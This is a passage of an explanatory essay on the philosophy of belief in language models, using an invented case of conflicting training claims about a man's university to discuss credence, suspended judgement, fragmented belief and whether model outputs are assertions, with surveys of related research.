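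For Model B, the rule's result depends on which probabilities the tester uses. Under each separate wording, the model gives one answer with 100% probability, so it would firmly believe Arden under three wordings and Belmar under two. Averaged over all five wordings, Arden's probability is 60%, but this average depends on which questions the tester chose. If the tester replaced one of the Arden wordings with another question about Cavalli's degree that the model answered with Belmar, Arden's average would fall to 40%, and the model would count as believing Belmar even though it hadn't changed.

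More generally, word probabilities are a poor guide to a model's beliefs because, after training on rewards, a probability near 100% may reflect what earned the reward rather than the model's confidence in the claim. A better test is to ask the model how likely it is that Cavalli went to Arden, and to offer it bets at different prices. If Model A has a credence of 0.6, it should buy a ticket that pays $1 if Cavalli went to Arden at any price below 60 cents and refuse it at any higher price, however the tester words the offer. If Model B says that Cavalli attended only one university, but the highest price it accepts drops from nearly a dollar to nearly nothing when the tester replaces "attended" with "took his degree at", no single credence describes its state.

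## Whether the model suspends judgement

A person who is 60% sure that Cavalli went to Arden might decline to say where he studied, because the reports conflict and she hasn't made up her mind. Model A has the same probabilities, so it is tempting to say that it has suspended judgement too. But at least four states can lie behind answers that are uncertain or that change:

- No information: the model learned nothing about Cavalli's education, so any university it names is a guess.
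- A middling credence: the model gives Arden a probability that is neither high nor low, such as 0.6.
- Suspended judgement: the model has a settled neutral attitude to the question of where Cavalli studied.
- Wavering: the model is sure of Arden on one occasion and of Belmar on another, and is never undecided.

A tester might get the answer Arden one day and Belmar the next in any of the four cases. Some of the states can also occur together, since a person who has suspended judgement may still think one answer is more likely.

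### An attitude to a question

In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement requires an attitude that expresses indecision about the answer, not just the lack of a belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it. Thinking about the question isn't enough either. In one of her examples, a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on a jury in 1970, but the plumber calls and he forgets about it. He has no belief about the answer, but he isn't agnostic. In another, someone is so afraid of spiders that she refuses to form any view about their eyesight. She isn't agnostic either, because she is avoiding a thought and doesn't care what the truth is. McGrath makes a similar point about rocks, which neither believe nor disbelieve anything but aren't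 neutral.

According to Friedman, someone can suspend judgement and still favour one answer, as long as she hasn't decided that it is true. Model A's lean towards Arden therefore doesn't rule out suspension.

Friedman also argues, in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (2024), that suspending judgement is an attitude to a question, not to its possible answers. We say that someone "suspends judgement about where Cavalli studied", but not that she "suspends judgement that he studied at Arden". A person who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgement about what the earth's core consists of, although she can't have any attitude to the answer "sulphur". If this is right, a tester could measure a model's probability for every university and still not know whether it has suspended judgement.

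Friedman goes further and compares suspension to curiosity, which involves an interest in finding the answer. McGrath objects that people can suspend judgement and give up inquiring, for example because the evidence is too messy. Friedman replies that a curious person needn't be currently investigating anything. This part of her view is the most contested, and a model could be neutral about Cavalli without being interested in finding the answer.

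### Credence or lack of belief instead

One rival view defines suspension without the extra attitude, treating belief as a high credence, disbelief as a low one and suspension as anything in between. On this view, Model A has suspended judgement if belief requires a credence above 0.6.

Friedman (2022), in *Committed Neutrality in the Rational Mind*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. He has almost no evidence about whether there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in Slough, so he suspends judgement, but he has no precise credence either. Sturgeon therefore identifies suspension with a credence spread over a wide enough range. If the range runs from l to u, Friedman takes his condition to be

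u − l > l and u − l > 1 − u.

A credence range from 0.3 to 0.7 meets Sturgeon's condition for suspension because its width of 0.4 exceeds the 0.3 gap between the range and 0 or 1. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 is too narrow, and a precise credence never meets the condition because its width is zero. Model A's precise credence of 0.6 therefore counts as suspension on the simple credence view but not on Sturgeon's. Friedman objects that, under Sturgeon's condition, nobody who knows a coin is fair could be agnostic about how it will land.

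Model B isn't undecided under any of the five wordings, though its probability of Arden runs from 0 to 1 across them. A range that wide would be complete suspension in Sturgeon's sense only if it described how undecided the model was at one time.

*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (del Rio, 2022) criticises another of Friedman's arguments against the credence view. With no evidence about a table's length, one may suspend judgement about whether it is exactly 2 metres long. But a table has so many possible exact lengths that nearly all of them must get a probability of 0, so suspension seems compatible with a credence of 0. Del Rio replies that the argument confuses two ways of lacking evidence. Philo has a ticket and no idea what it is for, while Sophie knows that hers is one of uncountably many in a lottery with one winner. Philo may suspend judgement about whether his ticket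 will win, but Sophie should be as confident as possible that hers won't. Del Rio still agrees with Friedman that suspension isn't a precise credence. The distinction is useful for the Cavalli example because a model that has learned nothing about Cavalli is in Philo's position, while one that has learned both claims has information about the main possibilities.

In *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, Guilielmo defends the older view that suspension is only a lack of belief, provided that the lack results directly from examining the question and being unable to judge. This excludes the man with the plumber, whose examination stopped before he reached that point. It would also exclude a model that names a university without reasoning first. A model that reasoned about Cavalli and reached no verdict could count as suspending judgement, even without any further attitude.

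### Four tests for a model

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute to look for suspension, because the rival views imply similar behaviour. The model should either decline to choose or say that accounts differ, if the question allows it. A prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" can only be completed with a name, and an undecided person might supply one too.

Second, it should do so under every wording. People sometimes have an excuse for failing this test. In a case Friedman discusses, someone suspends judgement about whether Matt is a millionaire but believes that MF is one, because he doesn't know that Matt is MF. That excuse doesn't apply to a model here, because all five questions about Cavalli use his full name.

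Third, the model's answers about Cavalli should differ from its answers about an invented person whom no training text mentions. If it outputs "I don't know" for both, the tester can't tell conflicting information from missing information. The tester can tell them apart if the model answers that some accounts of Cavalli give Arden and others Belmar, and doesn't offer Dunmore as a third possibility.

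Fourth, the model should draw no conclusions that depend on either claim. If it declines to name the university but then states which city Cavalli lived in as a student, it has relied on an answer it declined to give. It can still conclude that he went to university, because that follows from both claims. Guilielmo objects to defining suspension by a commitment not to use a claim or its denial as a premise, because this describes what a person ought to do rather than the state she is in. The objection is fair, but if a model breaks such a commitment, that is still evidence against suspension.

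| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines or reports the disagreement | No; its probabilities of Arden and Belmar add up to 100% | No; it always names one university |
| Does so under every wording | No, although its split is the same every time | No, and its answer changes |
| Separates conflict from ignorance | Needs a comparison with an invented person | Needs the same comparison |
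| Avoids conclusions that depend on either claim | Needs follow-up questions | Needs follow-up questions |

As described, neither model suspends judgement. Model A has a middling credence and might decline to answer if the tester told it that it could. Model B is further from suspending judgement because it is certain of an answer each time, which fits the description of wavering.

Failure on the first test would not be surprising, because each of the 100 mentions of Cavalli names one university and none includes the fact that the sources disagree. A model that only matched the frequencies of these texts would never report the disagreement. To report it, a model would have to combine two claims that never appear together in the texts.

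### How a split becomes a flat answer

Always picking the most likely word hides Model A's split completely, and less extreme settings hide part of it. Most software has a "temperature" setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, Model A outputs Arden 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, so the share rises to 69%, and at T = 0.1 it reaches 98%.

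Drawing many answers at T = 1 can recover the split. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, take the share of the most common sampled answer as the model's confidence. They prove that this overestimates confidence in small samples. With five answers from Model A, the most common one has an average share of 70%, and about a third of the time it is Belmar. Their alternative chooses the most common answer in one batch and measures its share in another. With five answers in the first batch, that share averages 54% for Model A, which is too low. Both errors shrink as the samples grow.

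Asking the model to describe its own split between answers works less well. *SelfReflect* (2025) scores how well a summary captures a model's distribution of answers, with lower scores being better. For Qwen2.5 32B, the single most likely answer scored 96. A summary the model wrote when prompted scored worse, at 102, or 105 if it reasoned first. A summary of ten sampled answers scored 91. The differences are small, perhaps partly because the model gave the same answer every time for 49% of the questions, but they suggest that a model can be split between answers without being able to report it on request.

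### Reporting that sources disagree

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such reports. They collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and put them to 32 models that had no documents or search tools. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both on 45.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 44.2%.

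These figures probably overstate how often models mention a disagreement unprompted, because the models were instructed to state every value they recalled and to note that sources disagree, which ordinary users don't ask for. Many of the disagreements also had an explanation, such as a difference in definition or measurement method. Cavalli's case is closer to what Pan and colleagues call direct reporting disagreements, for which the 32 models gave both answers only 18.0% of the time on average.

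Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of questions on which a model gave both answers by at most 0.46 percentage points in the four models tested. Random sampling therefore doesn't seem to make a single response more likely to mention both sides. Describing a person or thing by clues instead of by name also had little effect, with an average difference of 0.65 points across eight models. Changes on individual questions could still have cancelled out.

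A model that gives only one answer may never have learned the other, and so may have no conflict to suspend judgement about. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each answer in a public web collection. Models reported both answers more often when more documents supported the rarer one. When more documents supported the more common answer, the main difference was that models more often reported it alone. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' own training texts, but this pattern is what one would expect if many models had learned only the more common answer.

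That can't explain every failure. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B gave both reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death. When it reasoned first, it gave only 5 August 1962 and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". The model could produce the rival date, but after reasoning it denied that sources disagreed. But reasoning can also help, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points.

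The models did best on well-known disagreements. Thirty of the 32 gave both estimates of the death toll of the 1918 flu, but none gave both reported years for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints. Historians often discuss the uncertainty about the flu, so a model that gives both estimates may have learned to do so from texts that report the disagreement, rather than by detecting the conflict itself.

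### Declining to answer

Researchers have studied abstention, where a model declines to give a definite answer, much more than reports of disagreement. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

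None of their six categories covers conflicting sources. The closest, questions with no commonly agreed answer, was the only one the models handled fairly well. The models are also old, but the effect of reasoning training has a plausible cause that could persist. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in one series of models, the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a model with a credence of 0.6 in Arden has an expected score of 0.6 for naming it and zero for declining. Declining has the higher expected score only if a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points.

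Software can also determine when the model should decline to answer. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, used 1,433 questions that combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked each question directly and then through a fixed series of simpler questions. If the two final answers differed, the software replaced them with "I don't know".

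On one set of questions, this method caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. Across three models and six question sets, the method scored higher than asking in 17 of 18 comparisons, on a measure that also penalises rejecting correct answers. The exception was GPT-5.1 on a set called CRAG, where the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways, an error the method can't catch.

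Madhwal and colleagues used the most likely answer for all but one of their nine models. With that setting, Model A would say Arden both times, so the software would never make it decline, despite its middling credence. Model B would have to decline whenever the two prompts led it to different answers, as 6 of the 10 pairs of wordings do, even though it is certain each time. If answers were drawn at random instead, Model A would decline 48% of the time, but chance would determine whether it declined on a given occasion.

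### Abstention imposed from outside

When this software makes Model B output "I don't know", the network hasn't suspended judgement. One run gave the answer Arden and the other gave Belmar, and a program outside the network discarded both. If a user then asks which city Cavalli lived in as a student, the network can still name one.

One could instead attribute the attitude to the whole system, including the program. This is more convincing if the program checks every answer, so that the system also declines to name the city. But the system still wouldn't pass the third test, because two guesses about an unknown person can conflict as easily as two learned claims.

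Friedman allows that a person could become agnostic through a blow to the head or a brain operation, so further training or an instruction could in principle put a model into a state of suspended judgement. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more, though they doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty. To count as suspending judgement, the model must decline to answer because the question is open. A model trained to refuse all questions about people's education would decline to say where Cavalli studied, but not for that reason, and so would resemble the person who avoids thinking about spiders.

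Some evidence suggests that models have a suitable internal state but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain openly. For Cavalli, a researcher could look for a state that separates disputed facts from settled and unknown ones, then strengthen it. If the model then reported the disagreement under all five wordings and stopped naming the city where he studied, that would be good evidence of suspended judgement in the network itself.

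## Whether the model holds fragmented beliefs

Model B answers "Arden" with certainty under three wordings and "Belmar" with certainty under two, so neither a single belief nor suspended judgement describes it well. Its beliefs may instead be fragmented, with different wordings activating different parts.

### The street and the railway

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis explains that he never believed all three together, because his beliefs formed two overlapping fragments. One contained the street's direction, the other contained the railway's, and both contained the claim that they were roughly parallel. He used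 different fragments in different situations and didn't reason from a mixture of the two.

Model B's answers may have the same structure. "Cavalli was a student at Arden" corresponds to the street's direction, "Cavalli took his degree at Belmar" to the railway's, and "Cavalli attended only one university" to the claim that both fragments share. If so, the model should accept each claim when asked about it separately, but reject the statement that all three are true.

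On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment of their beliefs. Model B then believes the Arden claim and believes the Belmar claim, but doesn't believe that both are true. Lewis allows that one could instead count only what is true according to every fragment. Model B would then believe that Cavalli attended one university but have no belief about which.

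Crediting Model B with one inconsistent set of beliefs doesn't help, though it may seem simpler, for a reason Egan gives in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Someone who always acted on the whole contradiction would presumably be lost everywhere in Princeton, whereas Lewis, as Egan imagines him, confidently points north both on the street and by the railway, but in incompatible directions. Egan borrows a comparison between a fragmented believer and someone who steers by an atlas of several maps instead of a single impossible map.

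Fragmentation also differs from changing one's mind. In a passage of *Inquiry* (1984) quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker points out that an agent can be in two stable belief states at once, each displayed in different situations. This describes Model B better than wavering does, because its weights stay the same between questions. Before anyone asks about Cavalli, the model is already disposed to answer Arden to some questions and Belmar to others.

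### A table of what is available when

Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that a description of someone's mind should specify the situations in which each piece of information is available. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, for example, but only the second lets you quickly find out whose number you have. Similarly, their character Jack can give Beatrice Ogden's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number. GPT-5 showed a milder version of this, recalling fewer of its stored facts when questions were reversed.

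Elga and Rayo record such differences in an "access table", which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. Assuming Model B outputs that Cavalli attended one university, its table might look like this.

| What the question asks | Information available |
|---|---|
| Where Cavalli studied, what he attended or where he was a student | He went to Arden |
| Where he took his degree, or his alma mater | He went to Belmar |
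| How many universities he attended | One |
| Which city he lived in as a student | Not yet tested |

The table describes Model B better than the alternatives do. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. If she had suspended judgement, she would hesitate. Saying that she believes both things is incomplete, because it is equally true of a second witness who picks beardless men out of line-ups and describes a bearded one to the artist. Similarly, "believes both" doesn't distinguish Model B from a model that answers Belmar to questions about studying and Arden to questions about degrees.

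Elga and Rayo are more cautious than Lewis about calling each entry a belief. They think a person believes something only if her table predicts enough of the behaviour people would expect of a believer. Naming Belmar in answer to two questions is very little of that behaviour, so the rows about consequences matter more than the rows that name a university.

Fragmentation is a poor description of Model A. The model gives Arden a probability of 60% under every wording, so its table has only one row, which amounts to an ordinary credence. The claim that each random draw activates a different fragment would predict nothing, because nobody can identify the draw in advance.

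Intermediate cases are possible too. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a kind of choice. The model that gave Arden a probability of 90% in formal contexts and 30% in casual ones would need two such functions. The part of the entropy that comes from differences between wordings then measures how much the two functions differ.

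### What the separate pathways support

Fragmentation requires, among other things, that both claims can survive in the weights, and the signs of separate pathways for Arden and Belmar inside the network support this. But these signs come from conflicts like Model A's, so separate pathways can exist even when the wording doesn't determine which one the model uses.

The evidence is also weaker for real subjects than for invented ones. Pham and colleagues found that attention heads specialised for one of two competing facts were far more common for the conflicts they had planted in invented biographies than for conflicts about real subjects. They conclude only that distinct circuits "may" encode the competing claims.

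A clean separation between components would not settle whether the model's beliefs are fragmented either, because Elga and Rayo intend their tables to be neutral about the mechanism. The rows of a table need not correspond one-to-one with sets of components.

### Fragments that could fit any behaviour

A theory that can add a fragment whenever the behaviour changes may explain nothing. Norby develops this objection in *Against fragmentation* with the example of Magellan, a man whose beliefs about his town's streets are inconsistent in the way Lewis's were. Fragmentation implies that Magellan acts as if a claim is true when the fragment containing it is active. Norby argues that "active" means only that the fragment is guiding what he does, so the theory implies only that he acts as if the claim is true when he acts as if it is true. One could make the theory informative by listing the conditions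 under which he uses each belief, but the list would then be enough to predict what he does, and the fragments would be unnecessary.

Cavalli's case illustrates the danger. Five wordings with two possible answers each allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and a table with one row per wording can fit any of them. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows must be broad enough to describe behaviour systematically. If the tester decides in advance on one row for studying and another for degrees, the table fits only 4 of the 32 patterns. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin for each wording would still produce one of those four an eighth of the time, so a fit to five wordings is weak evidence.

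New wordings provide a better test. Model B's table predicts Arden for "Where was Niels Cavalli enrolled?" and Belmar for "Which university awarded Niels Cavalli his diploma?" If the table correctly predicted the answers to ten new questions, the chance of doing as well by tossing a coin would be about one in a thousand.

Norby could reply that a simple rule, "words about degrees lead to Belmar", predicts these answers without fragments. This is fair as long as the answers are only names of universities. Fragments explain more than the rule does only if the model also draws other conclusions from Belmar, such as where Cavalli lived.

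Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything psychologically real. People often need a cue to retrieve a memory (you may recall the capital of Oregon only after seeing "Sal"), and two memories in the same memory system can need different cues. Fragments would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), however, argues that cognitive science provides strong evidence that people store beliefs in fragments. Neither position settles how language models store facts, but researchers can at least inspect and alter a model's weights.

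His last objection is that fragmentation makes belief too easy. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In *The Problem of Deduction* (2012), Stalnaker uses "acceptance" for a broad class of attitudes that includes assuming and supposing as well as believing. You accept that the tooth is gold without believing it, but the fragmented theory would count this as a belief because it only requires you to act as if the tooth were gold in some circumstances.

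The best reply is to require that a belief affect a wide range of answers. If only the phrase "alma mater" produces Belmar, the model has a quirk about that phrase. If Belmar also shapes its answers about Cavalli's diploma, his graduation ceremony and the reunions he might attend, the case for belief is much stronger. It isn't obvious how wide the range must be, but the same is true of people's beliefs.

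### Fragments that last for one prompt

A fragment can persist when it isn't in use. Lewis could keep his belief about the railway while he was nowhere near it, and Model B's disposition to answer "Belmar" stays in its weights while nobody is asking about degrees. One objection is that a person's fragments guide what she does over months or years, whereas a wording affects one reply, but this partly confuses a fragment with its use.

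The contrast is more serious for learning. Egan points out that a full description of a fragmented believer must include which evidence each fragment responds to. Lewis could correct his picture of the railway while walking beside it and keep the correction. A language model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so it loses anything it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it.

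There is evidence that a model's beliefs are partly lasting and partly temporary. The probabilities that Smolin and Wilder collected depended heavily on the reasoning a model had just written, but answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped to predict answers that followed another. Separate runs of the same model therefore tended to have similar beliefs.

The temporary part can also change greatly within a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. Opinions may be easier to change than a fact such as where a man studied, but a tester should still check whether the effect of a wording lasts through several unrelated exchanges.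 If it disappears after one reply, the comparison with Lewis is weaker.

### The beliefs of imitated authors

The fragmented beliefs might be those of the different authors whose texts the model learned from. The forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compares GPT-3, a model from 2020, to a library of books by different authors. It suggests that GPT-3 might appear to have different beliefs about the shape of the earth depending on whether it was continuing text in the style of a schoolbook or a flat-earth rant. If this explanation is right, Model B answers Belmar because the question sounds like the start of a text by someone who believed that was the answer.

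The experiment with newspapers and novels counts against the simplest form of this reading, but the model could still be responding to narrower cues, such as a phrase that only one group of authors uses. One could test for such cues with a fact that doesn't depend on the university. Suppose the authors who name Arden also say that Cavalli was born in 1950, while those who name Belmar say 1952. If questions that mention a degree also lead the model to answer 1952, it is probably reproducing what one group of authors wrote. If they change its answers about the university and what follows from it, but not about the birth year, imitation of a whole group is a poor explanation.

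Even if the result is positive, the beliefs could still be the model's own. A woman may learn one story about a relative from her grandmother and a conflicting one from her uncle, and use each in different company without noticing the conflict. Both beliefs are hers, although other people supplied them. An actor who repeats the grandmother's story on stage doesn't believe it, because he stops relying on it when he leaves the stage. The corresponding check for a model is to tell it that only the true answer matters, offer it bets on that answer, and see whether it still names different universities under the two wordings.

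### Asking for consequences

Suppose the model's parameters encode that Arden is in the inland city of Corham and that Belmar is in Port Lisle. If Model B has a fragment in which Cavalli went to Belmar, then when a question activates that fragment, the model should also answer that he lived in Port Lisle as a student. It should name people who studied at Belmar in the same years as his likely classmates.

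Asking the model where Cavalli took his degree and then, in the same conversation, which city he lived in proves little. Once the answer "Belmar" appears there, the model can work out the city from that text, just as it could if a user had typed in "Dunmore".

The tester should ask about a consequence of the fact, such as the city, without letting the model name a university. One conversation could ask "In which city did Niels Cavalli take his degree?" and another "In which city was Niels Cavalli a student?" The model must answer without writing out its reasoning, because that would put the university's name back into the text. As a further check, the tester can edit the conversation so that the other university appears as the model's own answer.

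| What the conversation contains | If the wording selects a set of beliefs | If the model only reads the university from the text |
|---|---|---|
| The wording and the model's answer | The city matches the answer | The city matches the answer |
| The wording but no answer | The city changes with the wording | The wording has no effect on the city |
| The wording and the opposite university, planted as the answer | The city sometimes matches the wording | The city always matches the planted answer |

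The middle row is the most informative, but it needs two comparisons. One is with people who have no connection to either university, in case the word "degree" makes Port Lisle more likely for everyone. The other is with people whose university is not in dispute, because a model may store the facts that someone went to Belmar and that Belmar is in Port Lisle but fail to combine them.

Such a failure would not be evidence for or against fragmented beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a machine that Stalnaker invented. One part detects whether one number is odd, and another part does the same for a second number. Their outputs together determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a part that combines them. The article argues that such limits come from how a system processes information and need not mean that its beliefs are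 fragmented.

The test also distinguishes the two invented models. Suppose the tester asks for the university in one conversation and the city in another, using the same kind of wording, and the software draws answers at random. If Model A's cities follow the same 60/40 split, its two answers will be consistent 52% of the time. Model B's answers will always be consistent if each wording selects a coherent set of beliefs.

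A tester can also compare how firmly the model holds an answer it reached in different ways. According to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), two states are the same belief only if every way of reading them gives the same result, both now and after the same new evidence. In the paper's experiments on open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of earlier observations had as much effect as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 or 64. A model can therefore be easier or harder to correct depending on how it arrived at a prediction. For Cavalli, the tester could present the same evidence for Arden after the model has answered Belmar itself and after the tester has planted that answer. If the model abandons the planted answer sooner, it was doing more than reading the text when it had answered Belmar itself.

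*Illusions of Confidence?* comes fairly close to the consequence test. It covers 2,000 settled facts, each with about eight related ones, including prerequisites and logical implications. The score for each fact is the model's accuracy on that fact multiplied by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related facts. If a model always gets the main fact right and gets two related facts right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6.

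The researchers then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, and showed the model other agents giving a wrong answer or discussing misleading facts. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering fell by 11.3 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 22.6 points on the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures how stable a belief is across a model's wider set of beliefs. Among beliefs with the same probability, the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

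Both results suggest that an answer's probability and its connections to other answers both matter, but neither shows that a model has two rival sets of connected answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* uses facts with one accepted answer and doesn't test whether related answers change when the main question is reworded. Adding conflicting facts and the two kinds of wording would make its method the test needed for Model B.

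### Whether fragmentation is a fault

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that standards of rationality apply to some language models but not to others. On their view, a model that is subject to these standards is irrational if it has contradictory beliefs, as a person would be, while other models, like a toaster, are neither rational nor irrational.

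Their argument starts from the idea that being false makes a belief defective, but not something imagined. For a model trained only to predict text, the standard for internal states is whether they help it predict the training texts. If those texts contradict one another, a good predictor may have to reproduce the contradiction. Such a model has no beliefs in their sense, even if it represents the world, and it doesn't have to be consistent. People do, because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

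Further training can change the standard. When human raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and contradictory states can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to models trained this way. They acknowledge the difficulty that raters reward what they believe to be true. A rater who had read the careless obituary would reward the answer "Arden".

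To apply the norms to degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in a claim as

credence = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)],

where the probabilities are those of the possible replies to "Is it the case that …?" If the model assents with probability 0.45, dissents with probability 0.30 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6.

Suppose Model B accepts both "Cavalli studied at Arden" and "Cavalli took his degree at Belmar" with certainty (a credence of 1). Cavalli attended only one university, so at most one of these claims is true. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Model B scores 1 if one claim is true and 2 if neither is. A credence of 0.5 in each claim would score 0.5 in either case. Model B is therefore less accurate than it could have been,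 whichever university Cavalli attended, and this is why incoherence is a fault in anything that aims at truth.

The cause of a particular model's contradictions is harder to identify. Most models in use were first trained to predict contradictory texts, then given training that rewards truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues note that when such a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to form coherent beliefs, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in the texts it learned. In a companion experiment, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial texts whose incoherence they could measure. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the texts, but its belief revisions fell far short of ideal Bayesian reasoning.

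Fragmentation isn't always worse than unity, either. Egan argues that someone who forms beliefs by an unreliable method may do well to keep those beliefs apart, so that they don't affect everything else she thinks. This would justify a model in keeping what it learned from careless sources apart from what it learned from careful ones. It doesn't justify Model B's fragmentation, unless questions about degrees happen to draw on better sources than questions about studying do.

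Repairing the fragmentation could still make the answers less accurate. Lewis replaced both of his earlier directions with a new one, and came to think that the street and the railway run northeast–southwest. A model trained only for consistency might instead always answer Arden, because more of its training texts name it. If Cavalli in fact went to Belmar, Model B was right under two of the five wordings, and the repaired model would be wrong under all five.

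## What an assertion by such a model is worth

A user asks Model B where Cavalli got his degree, and it answers "Belmar". Whether the user can rely on that answer is a separate question from whether the model has asserted it, in the sense of vouching for it as a person would. A thermometer asserts nothing, but you can usually rely on its reading, and a habitual liar asserts many things you shouldn't rely on.

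### Whether the model asserts anything

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. First, providing information is arguably part of a chatbot's function, at least after training that rewards true answers. Second, chatbots seem to use sentences for different purposes. A false sentence is acceptable in a story that a user asked for but is an error in reply to a factual question, which suggests that the reply presents it as fact. Third, chatbots behave much like people who assert things. They defend an answer when a user challenges it, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it in the next sentence, and retract it when the user shows that it is wrong.

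Model B fits this last description only within a single conversation. It might give one user a long defense of "Belmar" and give another user the answer "Arden". We hold people to what they told someone else yesterday, and Model B would not meet that standard.

Williams and Bayne also set out four objections. A model may not understand its own sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, may not keep track of what its listener thinks, and may not be subject to the norms that govern assertion.

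The objection about intentions is that speaking is a kind of action, and acting requires an intention. One test is whether we can distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate wrong answer. A police officer can misread a number plate, or she can write down the wrong number on purpose. If that distinction makes no sense for a language model, the argument goes, then the model only functions or malfunctions, and it doesn't speak. Model B's "Belmar" looks like a malfunction, since nobody would suspect the model of trying to mislead people who ask about degrees. Williams and Bayne reply that models may have states that play part of the role of an intention. Researchers have found internal states that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish, and can start or stop the task by altering those states.

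*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. Since understanding minds requires a causal theory, it concludes that models can't understand minds and so can't perform speech acts. The argument depends on its first premise, which is an empirical claim about what models can learn.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, focus on norms. They argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain the idea, a sanction works only if hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker responds to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to complain. The thermometer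 responds to the complaints, but they are not sanctions because nothing bad happens to it. Users who catch Model B contradicting itself can stop trusting it, and its developers may retrain it, but there is little reason to think the model has interests that either response would harm.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models can't assert, because assertion is a way of passing on knowledge that depends on cooperation, and models aren't cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker respects the hearer by taking her goal into account when deciding what to say. In a joint activity, respect calls for respect in return, so if a model respected us in this way, we would owe it the same. Almotahari thinks we don't, and concludes that models aren't cooperative. Someone who thinks they are could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that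 we do owe them some respect.

Almotahari quotes an example from Freiman and Miller that gives his opponents a good reply. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, so if the employee's is an assertion, why isn't the computer's? Almotahari suggests that a model may be like a reliable clock. We can read facts off it, but it doesn't tell us them as an informant would.

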